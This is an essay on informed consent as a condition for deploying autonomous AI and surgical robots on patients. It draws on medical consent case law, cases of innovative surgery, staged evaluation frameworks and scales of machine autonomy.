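# Informed consent as a condition for deploying autonomous AI on people

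## What informed consent is and what it does

Informed consent is a competent person's voluntary permission for someone to do something to them, given with an understanding of the facts that matter to the choice. Doctors need it before most operations, and researchers need it before most experiments on people. Some argue that the same condition should govern autonomous AI systems, which decide and act without a human authorising each step. On this view, which borrows its terms from medicine, nobody should run such a system on people until those people know what it is and have agreed to it.

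Suppose a surgeon proposes to use a robot to operate on a woman's cataract, a clouding of the lens of the eye. For one step, the robot would move the instruments by itself while the surgeon watched, ready to stop it. *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*, an article from the European Society of Cataract and Refractive Surgeons (ESCRS), describes ten real robotic cataract operations from October 2025. The surgeon, Dr Devgan, controlled the robot throughout five of them. In the other five, the surgeon controlled it for part of the operation and only supervised it for the rest. Devgan compared supervision-only surgery, the eventual aim, to riding in a Tesla on autopilot.

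Few patients will receive such an offer yet. In *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, Jacobs (2026) notes that AI-trained robots have removed gallbladders without direct human intervention. But in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, Nordqvist (2026) describes a research demonstration that used experimental tissue, and adds that surgeons still control operations in hospitals.

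### A power to permit

Without the woman's agreement, the surgeon's cut into her eye would be an assault rather than treatment, however skilful it was. Consent turns an act that would have wronged someone into one that does not, which philosophers sometimes call its moral "magic". *Informed Consent*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats consent as a legitimacy requirement. A substantial intervention in a capable adult's body is impermissible unless she has validly agreed to it, even if it would help her, her doctors recommend it and she agreed to it last week before changing her mind. The entry makes an exception where refusal would put other people in severe danger.

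People always give permission for an act under some description. A patient may have agreed to "cataract surgery", to "cataract surgery by this surgeon", or to "cataract surgery in which a robot performs one step unaided", and these are different permissions. Much of the dispute about autonomous machines is over which description the patient must agree to.

Consent is valid when four conditions are met. The patient must be competent to make the decision; if she is not, her doctors follow an advance directive or a proxy's decision. Her doctors must also disclose the relevant facts. They fail to do so if they lie, or if they explain in Latin when they can see she does not follow. According to *Informed Consent*, consent can still be valid when side effects are unknown only because the science is young. This matters for any new machine, although the doctor presumably has to admit what is unknown.

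The patient must also understand what she is told, though there is disagreement about how much understanding consent requires. Some hold that a patient who has misunderstood the main risks has not authorised anything. Others reply that a fair opportunity to understand is enough, since otherwise a patient could invalidate her own consent by ignoring a clear explanation. Finally, she must choose voluntarily. Her choice is not voluntary if someone threatens to leave her seriously worse off unless she agrees, and medical ethics usually treats a well-founded fear that her care will suffer if she declines in the same way.

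Consent must meet these conditions, but a refusal is binding even when it is uninformed. If our patient refuses the operation because she has confused the robot with some other device, her surgeon may correct her but may not force the operation on her. A veto (the power to stop an act by refusing it) therefore requires far less of the person who holds it than consent does.

Doctors need a patient's consent, it seems, because she has the right to decide who has access to her body. On this view, a demonstrably safer robot still needs her permission, and its safety is a reason she might agree. Another familiar reason for asking is protection, since patients know their own interests and care about them more than their doctors do. If that were the only reason, a robot with a better record than the surgeon would weaken the case for asking. Yet doctors may not force a transfusion on a competent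 Jehovah's Witness, even to save her life. Respect for autonomy is the usual next explanation, but it also has gaps. As the encyclopedia entry points out, a surgeon who tries an experimental procedure on an anaesthetised patient gravely wrongs her, though she was performing no action for the surgeon to thwart.

### How the courts moved from permission to disclosure

Mary Schloendorff entered the New York Hospital in January 1908 with a stomach complaint. Her doctors found a lump and, by her account, told her they could identify it only by examining her under ether. She agreed to the examination but said there must be no operation. While she was unconscious, a surgeon removed a tumour. She then developed gangrene in her left arm and lost some of her fingers. In *Schloendorff v Society of N.Y. Hosp* (1914), Judge Benjamin Cardozo of the New York Court of Appeals classed the wrong as trespass,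 which is more serious than negligence, because every mentally competent adult has "a right to determine what shall be done with his own body". He made an exception for emergencies in which the patient is unconscious and treatment cannot wait.

She lost the case, although it produced the most quoted sentence in the law of consent. She had sued the hospital, and Cardozo held that the surgeons were independent professionals and that a charitable hospital was not liable for their wrongs. The doctors had also disputed her account, which the court assumed to be true only because of the stage the case had reached. Lombardo (2025), in *The Craze for Legal Proceedings*, later found in the hospital's archive that her testimony was almost certainly accurate. Hospital officials knew this but contested her claim anyway, following a policy of denying all liability that was more than thirty years old.

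Schloendorff had refused surgery. Courts took longer to settle whether consent is valid when the patient knew too little. In 1959 Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old clerk-typist at the FBI, had a laminectomy, the removal of the rear arch of a vertebra, for pain between his shoulder blades. His surgeon, Dr Spence, did not mention a risk of paralysis that he later put at about one per cent. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence said it was no more serious than any other. The day after surgery Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. He was still on crutches at the trial in 1968.

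Spence defended his silence as good medical practice because the warning might have scared patients away from surgery they needed. Most American courts at the time would have judged that defence by the professional standard, meaning what doctors customarily disclosed. In *Canterbury v. Spence*, Judge Robinson (1972) rejected that standard. He doubted that any real custom existed, and suspected that doctors called as witnesses would present their own opinions, or a mere habit of silence, as custom. More fundamentally, he objected that letting doctors set the standard gave them a decision that belongs to the patient. He adopted the reasonable-patient standard instead, which requires doctors to disclose material risks. A risk is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable person deciding whether to go ahead, given what the doctor knows, or should know, about the patient's situation.

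The ruling gave Canterbury a new trial and set limits on the duty to disclose. A doctor need not mention every remote risk, or dangers like infection that everyone knows about, and may stay silent if the information itself would harm the patient. Robinson kept this last exception narrow, so a doctor may not withhold information for fear that the patient will refuse treatment. A patient who sues must also show that the undisclosed risk came about and that a prudent person who knew of it would have declined the treatment. The patient therefore has no negligence claim if the risk never materialises, though one might well think the patient was wronged.

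The United Kingdom's Supreme Court reached a similar position in 2015, in a case where the size of the risk depended on whether one counted a complication of birth or the injuries it could cause. Nadine Montgomery, a diabetic woman just over five feet tall, was expecting her first baby in 1999. Diabetic mothers tend to have babies with broad shoulders, and the chance that the shoulders would stick in the pelvis (shoulder dystocia) was 9 to 10 per cent. Grave injury to the baby was far less likely. In such births, the nerves of the arm were damaged in about 0.2 per cent of cases, and the umbilical cord was blocked, which can cause cerebral palsy or death, in under 0.1 per cent. Her obstetrician, Dr McLellan, did not mention shoulder dystocia because she thought a bad outcome very unlikely and believed that if she raised it "everyone would ask for a caesarean section". The baby's shoulders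 stuck, and twelve minutes passed between the appearance of his head and his delivery. He was left with cerebral palsy and a paralysed arm.

The Scottish courts had focused on the small risk of grave injury and excused the doctor for not mentioning it because other responsible doctors would also have said nothing. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, Lords Kerr and Reed (2015) focused on the larger risk that the baby would get stuck during delivery. They reasoned that this is an emergency for the mother whether or not the child is harmed, and that no woman would face the remedies calmly. They ruled for Montgomery and replaced the professional standard with a two-part test. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The second part protects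 patients with unusual concerns, whom a reasonable-person test alone can leave out.

Under the judgment, whether a risk is material to the cataract patient depends on the nature of the harm, what she hopes to gain and what else she could choose, as well as on the risk's probability. The doctor must disclose reasonable alternatives and variants as well as risks, and the same operation with the surgeon's hand on the instruments throughout looks very much like a variant. McLellan said that she would have explained the danger had Montgomery asked about specific risks, and the trial judge thought a general worry about the baby's size was not enough to trigger the duty. The Supreme Court did not make the duty depend on such questions. That seems plainly right for machines, since a patient who has no idea that a robot might act alone will not ask whether it does. Kerr and Reed described the doctor's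 role as a dialogue, which a doctor does not achieve by overwhelming the patient with technical information and having her sign a form.

### Why research carries stricter rules

The rules for experiments have a separate origin in *The Nuremberg Code* of 1947, which came out of the trials of physicians who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. It makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential", with none of the exceptions that courts allow in treatment for emergencies or information that would harm the patient. The subject must be told the experiment's nature, duration, purpose and method, and every hazard one could reasonably expect. Whoever starts, directs or takes part in the experiment is personally responsible for the quality of the consent and cannot safely delegate that duty.

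In 1979 an American national commission explained in the Belmont Report (HHS, *Read the Belmont Report*) why research might need more disclosure than treatment. The report separates practice, which aims only to help the individual patient and has a reasonable expectation of success, from research, which tests a hypothesis to produce general knowledge. The commission thought the professional standard inadequate for research, because research happens where professionals have no common understanding to report. It also found the reasonable-patient standard too weak, because a research subject, who is in essence a volunteer taking on risks for the sake of knowledge, may want to know considerably more than a patient who needs care. It tentatively suggested asking what a "reasonable volunteer" would want to know.

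Not everyone finds the contrast convincing. *Informed Consent* observes that many researchers care a great deal about their subjects' health while some clinicians are mainly after money, and that independent review can make a study safer than comparable treatment. This objection doesn't refute the commissioners' point about missing common understanding, but that point doesn't separate research from treatment very well. It also applies to innovative surgery, which surgeons offer as treatment before anyone knows its results well. The robot's unaided step could easily fall into the same category. The commissioners did not think novelty alone made a procedure research, though they wanted radically new procedures to enter formal research early.

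### Persons, machines and those nearby

So far, "autonomy" has meant a property of persons. The Belmont Report describes an autonomous person as "capable of deliberation about personal goals" and of acting under the direction of that deliberation. Engineers use the word to mean how much a machine decides and does without a human authorising or performing each step, so a robot can be highly autonomous with no goals of its own to deliberate about. Consent protects the patient's autonomy. Although the word is the same, a machine's autonomy gives it no claim to act that competes with the patient's. It is a fact about the equipment, which she may or may not want to know.

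An autonomous system can involve direct subjects, users and bystanders. The cataract patient is the direct subject, the person on whom the system acts. The surgeon and the hospital are the users, since they choose to run it. In a driverless taxi, the passenger is arguably both. A pedestrian crossing in front of the taxi is a bystander, a third party whom the system puts at risk. Medical consent law developed around the doctor and the patient, who is the direct subject, so it offers little ready-made guidance about bystanders such as the pedestrian.

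### The argument for consent before deployment

Put as premises, the case for requiring consent runs like this:

1. An act that imposes a serious risk on a person is permissible only with that person's valid consent.
2. Deploying autonomous AI on people imposes serious risks on them.
3. Consent is valid only if the person has learned the material facts.
4. The system's level of autonomy, its novelty and its failure rates are material facts.

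Deploying autonomous AI on people is permissible only if they have consented after learning how much it does on its own, how new it is and how often it fails.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise, and the first is the easiest to challenge. Imposing a risk means exposing someone to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm happens. *Schloendorff* concerned the narrower matter of cutting a woman's body. The premise extends that rule from touching people to endangering them, and much of ordinary life breaks the extended rule. As *Informed Consent* remarks, nobody thinks that a change in traffic regulations needs each citizen's consent, although it may greatly alter the number of deaths. The premise looks secure for surgery, apart from emergencies, but applying it to the pedestrian needs a defence that medical law does not supply.

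The second premise is true of some systems, such as a robot that moves a blade inside an eye, but mostly false of software that sorts a clinic's post, because it rarely imposes a serious risk. The third has slightly less legal support than people often assume. Although Robinson wrote that an uninformed consent gives a surgeon no authority to operate, Canterbury's surviving claim was for negligence. It alleged that Spence had broken a duty to inform him, and the time limit for battery (unauthorised touching) had already passed. *Montgomery* is also based on a duty of reasonable care. Someone can think that a doctor wrongs a patient by keeping quiet and still hesitate to say that the patient never consented. The fourth premise is partly a question of fact. Under the reasonable-patient standard, it depends on what people in the patient's position would care about, and it could be true of the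 level of autonomy in one operation and false in another.

The "only if" in the conclusion makes consent a necessary condition of deployment. It leaves open whether consent is sufficient, that is, whether agreement from the people affected would be enough to make a deployment permissible. People easily confuse the two claims, but medicine distinguishes them. After the demand for voluntary consent, *The Nuremberg Code* lists nine further requirements. One of them forbids experiments that investigators have reason to expect will kill or disable, with a possible exception for physicians who experiment on themselves. *The Belmont Report* adds separate tests for the balance of risk and benefit and for the fair selection of subjects. Consent is not sufficient in treatment either. Canterbury sued over careless surgery as well as the failure to warn him about paralysis, and a full warning would have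 addressed only the second complaint.

The distinction between necessary and sufficient conditions also applies to objections. Doctors can treat an unconscious patient in an emergency, which shows that consent is not always necessary, but not whether it is sufficient when they can get it. If a patient freely agrees to treatment by a dangerous robot, that shows at most that consent is insufficient, since her surgeon still had to ask her. Consent also doesn't cover risks to other people. A taxi passenger may have read every failure rate the company publishes and accepted the ride with a clear head, but she has consented only to the risk to herself, and the pedestrian hasn't consented at all.

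## What patients are owed when an operation is new

A new drug must go through clinical trials and win a regulator's approval before doctors can routinely prescribe it. By contrast, surgeons develop most new procedures outside trials and without regulatory oversight, according to *Informed consent for innovative surgery*, a survey of American surgeons and patients. The Royal College of Surgeons of England, in *Surgical Innovation, New Techniques and Technologies* (2019), acknowledges that there are few regulatory requirements. It tells surgeons to get their medical director's approval and follow their hospital's own rules. When no national regulator reviews an operation before its first use, the patient depends heavily on what the surgeon tells them.

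Surgery and autonomous AI are also alike in that their results depend on the setting. The result of an operation depends on who performs it, with which team and where, whereas a pill has the same contents in every hospital. Saini, Jassar and colleagues (2026), in *From scanner to scalpel*, point out that medical models that do well in controlled studies may do worse in a new institution, with a different scanner or with different patients. The parallel isn't perfect, because surgical robots need certification as medical devices. But a certificate covers the equipment, and a surgeon can still use a familiar machine in a way that nobody in the country has tried.

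### Variation, innovation and research

Surgeons regularly depart from the textbook. A surgeon who combines steps from two standard operations to suit a particular patient has made a routine variation, and may not feel that she has invented anything. Surgical research investigates techniques that need much more evaluation before they are ready for ordinary care. Innovation falls somewhere between routine variation and research. The College includes new techniques, modified strategies and innovative instruments in its definition of innovation, and admits that there is no settled boundary between innovation and variation.

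*Information standards for innovative surgery* (Hoffmann, Elliott and colleagues, 2025) defines a procedure as innovative if a change to it, planned or unplanned, makes its benefits, risks and consequences uncertain. An established operation can therefore count as innovative when a surgeon first performs it, whereas the College classes that as introducing a procedure rather than innovating. The paper's definition seems better for consent, because the patient bears the uncertainty whether it comes from the technique or the surgeon.

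In practice, surgeons often decide for themselves whether an operation counts as new. For *Discussing surgical innovation with patients*, Zahra, Paramasivan and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 English surgeons and 16 people who oversee new procedures. The interviewees agreed that patients should be told more when an operation is innovative, but some described cases where patients had not been. One surgeon did not tell patients how his own version of a chest operation differed from the usual one, because he thought the difference "far too technically nuanced" for them. Another recalled a hospital committee deciding that his procedure was only a variation, and was pleased that its members could not follow the technicalities. A software company that decides for itself whether an update is "minor" would have much the same discretion.

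The best-known framework for evaluating new operations in stages is IDEAL, published in 2009, whose name stands for idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. In the idea stage, one or a few surgeons try the procedure on very few patients to see whether it can work. During development, they treat a small, selected group and keep changing the technique. In exploration, many surgeons adopt and refine the procedure and work out which patients it suits. By the assessment stage, the technique has stopped changing, so researchers can compare it with standard treatment, ideally in a randomised trial. In long-term study, registries track rare and late harms for as long as surgeons use the procedure. A 2019 update added a preclinical stage before the first patient.

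The College's summary of the stages calls for ethical approval during development, exploration and assessment, but only "sometimes" at the idea stage, when least is known. The framework is also voluntary, and *Examining the application of the IDEAL framework in the reporting and evaluation* found that surgeons have not widely applied it to new procedures. Those who do may apply its stages loosely. One study in a later review, *Identifying and reporting modifications to surgical innovation*, was labelled as idea stage although it had 37 patients.

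### Gallbladders and the learning curve

In 1987 the French surgeon Philippe Mouret introduced laparoscopic removal of the gallbladder, which uses a camera and instruments passed through small cuts. Patients recovered faster and had smaller scars. *Learning Curves for New Procedures*, by Gibbs and Auerbach, describes how quickly surgeons came to prefer it despite a lack of evidence that it was safe. After several deaths and complications, New York State's health department issued guidelines on which surgeons should be allowed to do it.

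The most serious danger was damage to the bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. *Two Case Reports of Biliary Tract Injuries during Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* puts the rate of this injury in open surgery at only 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. For laparoscopic surgery, *Validation of the new “Brandenburg Acute Bile Duct (BABD) injury classification” system* cites an analysis of 307,788 cases by Pucher, Brunt and colleagues (2018), *Outcome trends and safety measures after 30 years of laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, in which the rate fell from 0.69 per cent between 1994 and 1999 to 0.22 per cent between 2010 and 2014. These figures come from different groups of patients, so the comparison is rough, but a patient in the mid-1990s seems to have faced several times the usual risk in return for an easier recovery. Many people might have accepted that trade-off, but they needed to know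 about it.

*Bile Duct Injuries Following Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* attributes the early rise in injuries mainly to surgeons' inexperience and misreading of the patient's anatomy. Among 55 surgeons learning the operation, nine in ten injuries occurred within a surgeon's first 30 cases. In a statistical model of their results, the chance of injury was 1.7 per cent in a surgeon's first operation and 0.17 per cent in the fiftieth, so the average for the procedure would have greatly understated the risk to a surgeon's first patient.

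Surgeons use the term "learning curve" for the extra risk to patients while a surgeon or team becomes competent. It starts again with each new surgeon and hospital, even if the inventor mastered the technique years ago. The College notes that surgeons may not realise they are on the steepest part of the curve until they are past it. A surgeon in that position can't honestly tell a patient how much extra risk she faces, but he can tell her how many times he has done the operation.

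### Whether the surgeon must admit inexperience

Donna Johnson had a brain scan because of headaches. Dr Richard Kokemoor, a neurosurgeon in Wisconsin, diagnosed an enlarging aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery, at the back of her brain. He advised her to let him clip it, though he later acknowledged that it was not causing her headaches. When she asked how often he had done this surgery, he said "several" times and then, by her account, "dozens" and "lots of times". He had operated on aneurysms at that spot only twice, and never on a large one like hers. He clipped it successfully in October 1990, but the surgery left her unable to walk or to control her bladder and bowels, and damaged her sight and speech.

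Kokemoor had told her that the risk of death or serious impairment was 2 per cent. At the trial, her experts testified that one of the best aneurysm surgeons in the world had reported 10.7 per cent for aneurysms of that kind and size. Articles that Kokemoor had reviewed before operating gave about 15 per cent. Her side estimated the risk at 20 to 30 per cent for a surgeon with his experience. His own experts said 5 to 10 per cent, and he maintained that he had warned her that her aneurysm's location raised the risk.

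The surgeon in *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996) argued that a doctor must disclose the risks of a treatment but not the risks of a particular doctor. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected this argument. Justice Shirley Abrahamson imagined an operation with a general risk of 10 per cent that rises to 40 per cent in inexperienced hands. She wrote that it "defies logic" to make the doctor disclose the first figure but let him withhold the second. When surgeons' success rates differ substantially, choosing between them is a choice between treatments. Johnson, the patient, could have gone to the Mayo Clinic, 90 miles away.

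The ruling is narrower than this reasoning suggests. The court held that the jury could hear the evidence about experience, comparative risk and referral, but cautioned that doctors won't always have to give patients comparative statistics. Johnson had also asked the surgeon directly about his experience and, by her account, received a false answer, so the case doesn't settle whether a surgeon must volunteer his inexperience to a patient who doesn't ask. But Wisconsin follows the reasonable-patient standard from *Canterbury*, under which it's hard to see why her question should matter so much.

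Kokemoor also objected that such a duty would have no stopping point, since there is nearly always a better surgeon somewhere. The court replied that experience rarely makes such a clear difference to the risk. That limit makes sense for established operations, where doctors know roughly how much practice matters. With a new operation they often don't, and the patient then needs to hear that nobody yet knows how much the surgeon's inexperience adds to her risk.

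### A first operation in Newcastle

Stephen Pettitt, a 69-year-old music teacher with severe disease of the heart's mitral valve, went into the Freeman Hospital in Newcastle in February 2015. His surgeon, Sukumaran Nair, had offered to repair the valve with a da Vinci robot. The surgeon controls the robot's instruments from a console, so it does not act alone. The da Vinci had been on the market since 1999, but nobody in the United Kingdom had used it for this operation. Pettitt knew he would be the hospital's first such patient, according to *Robotic surgery and the coroner*, an article by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper.

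It was also Nair's first. He had practised on a simulator and watched four such operations but had received no one-to-one training, according to an article in Counsel, a magazine for barristers. Two proctors, experienced doctors who advise a colleague during a new procedure, attended but left before the end. They could not have intervened anyway because they were not registered with Britain's General Medical Council. Nair misaligned stitches, Pettitt bled heavily, and the team had no plan for switching to conventional surgery. They eventually finished by opening the chest, but Pettitt died of multiple organ failure, according to the Oxford Times' *Family wants lessons to be learned after death*.

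The inquest heard that conventional surgery would have carried a 1 to 2 per cent risk of death and that Pettitt would probably have survived it. The coroner, Karen Dilks, found that he died as a direct result of the operation and its complications, and partly because Nair used the robot, according to the BBC's *Newcastle robot surgery inquest*. She criticised the lack of any training benchmark and found no relevant guidelines on what to tell patients. In January 2019 Dilks sent a formal report on the death to the Royal College of Surgeons, which published its guide to innovation the following month.

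Pettitt had heard that the operation was a first, but Zahra and colleagues note that the inquest found he had not been fully informed about its risk compared with open surgery. Without that comparison, knowing that an operation is new is of little use to a patient, and the novelty may even attract him. The Royal College of Surgeons of England warns that patients tend to assume that newer is better, and that surgeons are prone to optimism about their own innovations. It suggests a compulsory cooling-off period, with a second visit at which the patient formally consents.

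A better conversation might have led Pettitt to choose open surgery. But if he had still agreed to the robot, he would have had the same untrained surgeon and the same proctors, who had no power to step in.

### What patients want to hear

The argument for consent before deployment depends on novelty being a material fact. *Informed consent for innovative surgery* offers some direct evidence from a survey of 85 surgeons and 383 patients who had recently had operations. Respondents imagined an operation to remove part of a liver by open surgery, by laparoscopy or with a robot, and rated how important it was to discuss each of 16 kinds of information beforehand.

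About 80 per cent of the patients said they could not decide without knowing whether it would be the surgeon's first time, whichever of the three techniques was used, including the standard open one. For the robotic operation, clear majorities of both patients and surgeons thought it essential to disclose that the procedure was new and that it might have unknown risks and benefits. Patients gave almost every kind of information more weight than surgeons did, especially how many operations the surgeon had done and how they had turned out. The operation was hypothetical, and respondents gave up nothing by calling a fact essential in a questionnaire. Even so, surgeons who disclose only what they themselves think matters will probably tell patients too little.

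Hoffmann and colleagues sought agreement on what patients should be told about a new operation. They drew up a first list from 44 interviews, 34 recorded consultations, 58 policy documents and 213 published studies. Patients, surgeons, lawyers, ethicists and regulators debated it in small groups, each with at least two patients, and voted anonymously. Approval required more than 70 per cent of voters to score the list from 7 to 9 on a nine-point scale and fewer than 15 per cent to score it from 1 to 3. After a public consultation, the final "core information set" had seven themes, two of which continue after the operation.

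| Theme | Before the operation | After the operation |
|---|---|---|
| What is new | That the procedure or device is new, and in what way | |
| Conflicts of interest | Any relevant interest of the surgeon or hospital | |
| Reasons for the innovation | Expected benefits and risks; why it suits this patient | Actual benefits and harms; any change in which future patients it suits |
| Alternatives | Other treatments, including none, and the freedom to choose them | |
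| Unknowns | That there are unknowns; that the surgeon may modify, stop or replace the procedure | What the surgeon changed or stopped, and why; anything unexpected |
| Expertise | That the surgeon's skill may differ from his skill in standard care; what that skill is | |
| Oversight | Approvals, safety monitoring and what happens if something goes wrong | |

Conflicts of interest include emotional ones, such as a surgeon's enthusiasm for his own idea. The surgeon should also make clear that declining the innovation will not affect the patient's care. The set is designed for British adults who can make their own decisions, and it covers what to discuss rather than how to discuss it. It would still have helped Pettitt, because it includes the surgeon's experience and the alternatives as well as the novelty of the operation.

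### From one surgeon to a fleet

Much of this applies to a cataract patient whose surgeon proposes to let a robot perform one step unaided. She should hear that the technique is new, what the surgeon could do by hand instead, what nobody yet knows about the results, who stands to gain if she agrees, and what happens if something goes wrong. She would be owed the same information about a new technique performed by a person.

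Experience is harder to compare between surgeons and robots. Each surgeon learns separately, and his early patients bear the added risk. Robots that run the same software share its abilities, so a machine new to a hospital may have a record of thousands of operations. This is an advantage, because fewer people might have to be early patients. But the record comes from a particular version of the software in particular settings, and it may not hold in a hospital with different equipment. Saini and colleagues also observe that developers can train an algorithm on millions of past observations and still have no evidence from live use.

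"Trained on a million operations" therefore does not answer the question Johnson asked Kokemoor. The cataract patient needs to know how many people this version has operated on, in hospitals like hers, and with what results. She also needs to know how many of these operations her surgeon has supervised, because supervising a robot and taking over from it are skills he has to learn, and a surgeon with an excellent record operating by hand may be a beginner at both.

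A fleet can also harm many people before anyone notices. Suppose an update contains a fault that injures one patient in 200, and 100 hospitals each use it for 20 operations a week. It will injure about ten people in the first week, while most of the hospitals see no injury at all. A single surgeon with the same failing, also doing 20 operations a week, would take about ten weeks to injure one. Each patient's risk is 1 in 200 either way, so the scale of the fleet hardly changes what she should hear about her own chances. But it does mean that the people running the fleet must pool reports from every hospital, stop the system quickly, and make sure that patients hear about injuries that happened even a few days before their own operations.

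New operations usually spread slowly enough to limit the early damage, because each surgeon has to learn them. A company can send new software to every hospital overnight, so it has to limit the damage deliberately. Saini and colleagues adapt the IDEAL stages to medical AI for this purpose. They want developers to test a system on live cases where feasible, without letting it influence care, and then gradually introduce it at more hospitals, with rules set in advance for stopping it or going back to an older version. Individual patients cannot secure these protections by consenting or refusing.

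Software can also change after a patient has agreed to it. Surgeons keep altering new operations too, through the early IDEAL stages, and the core information set includes warning patients of possible changes and telling them afterwards about any that were made. But a surgeon who changes course during an operation is usually responding to that patient, whereas a software update is not made for her in particular and may alter what she agreed to. If she agreed in March to a robot that makes one cut by itself, and an April update lets it make three, her permission does not cover the other two. A general warning that "the software may change" would not extend her permission to them, because she could not have known what she was accepting.

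The surgeon should ask for the patient's consent again if an update changes what the robot does alone, or its expected results, enough to matter to a reasonable person in her position. This test of materiality is a reasonable cut-off, since many updates will only correct the wording on a screen and asking again after every one would be absurd. Saini and colleagues would send each major update back to an earlier stage of evaluation, and any update that needs new evidence probably needs a new conversation with the patient as well. American regulators already let manufacturers specify some modifications in advance, along with the methods for validating them, and surgeons could describe those planned changes to a patient before she agrees. Software also has an advantage over a human surgeon, because a hospital can record exactly which version operated on her, while a surgeon may not know where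 he is on his learning curve.

In autonomous surgery, the duty to disclose needs to extend to the manufacturer as well as the surgeon. The Royal College of Surgeons of England places it on the surgeon, who rarely owns the new technology but decides whether to offer it. Surgeons can meet this duty only if they can find out the facts. Kokemoor knew how many of these aneurysms he had clipped, but a surgeon who supervises a robot may depend on its manufacturer to learn how it has performed elsewhere. The College already tells surgeons to be wary of companies that withhold early data on new devices as commercially sensitive, since the data may include bad outcomes. Manufacturers of autonomous systems should therefore have to give surgeons the results from every hospital that uses the same version. If a company refuses, the surgeon can at least tell the patient, who may well prefer to have the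 operation done by hand.

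## Levels of machine autonomy and what patients want to know about them

A cataract patient who is told only that a robot will perform one step by itself doesn't know how much control the surgeon keeps. The surgeon may draw the cut on a screen beforehand for the robot to follow, or the robot may choose where to cut. The surgeon may have to approve the cut before it begins, or may only be able to stop it once it has begun. A patient could reasonably accept one of these arrangements and refuse another.

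A surgical robot may follow the surgeon's hand for most of an operation but place a row of stitches unaided, so rating its overall autonomy doesn't help much. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, therefore classify each "task-action pair", meaning one action in one task within a particular clinic's workflow. Software that drafts letters to patients and books their scans would get two ratings, and the booking rating would change in a hospital where a nurse confirms each appointment. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, an article on human–robot collaboration, likewise warns that a single label can hide important differences. A robot may move very independently while a doctor approves every high-risk action, or it may do little by itself while nobody checks the advice behind its actions.

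### Two scales and two boundaries

In *Medical robotics* (2017), Yang, Cambias and colleagues proposed the six-level scale for surgical robots. Engineers already had levels of automation for cars but nothing similar for medical robots.

| Level | What the robot does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No autonomy | Follows the user's commands | Controls every movement |
| 1: Robot assistance | Guides or supports movement during a task | Keeps continuous control |
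| 2: Task autonomy | Performs a specific task, such as a row of stitches where the surgeon has indicated | Starts the task, monitors it and intervenes if necessary |
| 3: Conditional autonomy | Generates plans for a task and can perform it without close oversight | Chooses or approves a plan |
| 4: High autonomy | Makes medical decisions and operates, like a trainee surgeon | Supervises, as a qualified doctor |
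| 5: Full autonomy | Performs an entire operation | Nothing |

For a patient, the first big change comes at Level 2, where the surgeon takes their hands off the controls for part of the operation. The next comes at Level 3, where the machine may also make the plan. In 2017 Yang and colleagues thought that some devices had already reached Level 3, while Level 5 was science fiction. They also cautioned that a level's implications depend on the setting, so a Level 3 robot that helps someone around the house raises different problems from one in surgery.

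Liu and Liu designed their scale for software that can prepare orders, communicate with patients and start a chain of further steps. With a prescription for blood pressure tablets, software at A0 (informational support) might show the doctor her patient's readings. At A1 (advisory decision support), it recommends a renewal. At A2 (human-confirmed execution), it prepares the renewal and the doctor approves it. At A3 (bounded delegated action), it sends renewals by itself within limits set in advance. At A4 (adaptive autonomous management), it might run the treatment for months and change the dose as the readings change.

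Two boundaries on this scale matter most. Liu and Liu call the first, between A1 and A2, the action-enablement boundary, because from A2 on the system prepares actions that are ready to carry out. At A1 the doctor has to write an order herself, while at A2 the system has already written it and she releases it with one click. She still decides, but approving a finished order takes less thought than writing one, and a busy doctor may approve it without thinking. This is presumably why Liu and Liu want her authorisation at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case.

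The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. Beyond it, the system acts under a rule someone has approved for cases of that kind, without anyone considering or authorising the particular patient's case at the time. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also treats the step from advice to delegated execution as the critical one. Patients can easily miss this step because they receive the tablets either way.

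An action's level of autonomy depends partly on how finely one divides the action. A surgeon who marks a line for a stitching robot has authorised the row of stitches, which looks like A2, but he hasn't authorised each stitch, which looks like A3. Neither scale specifies which description to use. For consent, it seems best to divide the operation wherever something could go wrong that the patient would care about. If one badly placed stitch could cause a leak, she should be told that nobody approves each stitch individually.

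### Where existing systems fall

The da Vinci robot in Stephen Pettitt's operation is a Level 0 machine, because it moves only as the surgeon directs. His death shows that these levels don't measure danger or novelty. Of the robotic cataract operations of October 2025, those the surgeon controlled throughout belong at Level 0 or 1. In the others, the parts he only supervised belong at Level 2 or 3, depending on who planned the movements.

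Level 2 includes some familiar procedures. *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (Wu, Varnado and colleagues, 2026) lists LASIK (laser surgery to correct eyesight), hair transplants, knee replacements and radiosurgery among the procedures in which surgeons have used semi-autonomous robots. These robots typically carry out a plan that a surgeon has made. Research robots have operated with more autonomy, as in the gallbladder experiment on tissue.

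Software can have a good deal of autonomy without touching anyone. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives a screening result that no clinician has to interpret. The surgical scale does not cover it. On Liu and Liu's scale, issuing the result is probably A3. Any treatment that follows is a separate action, which a doctor may still decide on in the ordinary way.

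Doctronic, a prescription service in Utah, is designed to cross the delegation boundary partway through its trial. It is one of four AI pilots that Bruce (2026) describes in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, and has offered renewals of about 190 medicines at $4 each since January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) limits the system to renewing what a licensed clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system must pass the case to a clinician if pharmacy records show a newer prescription that differs, for example in dose.

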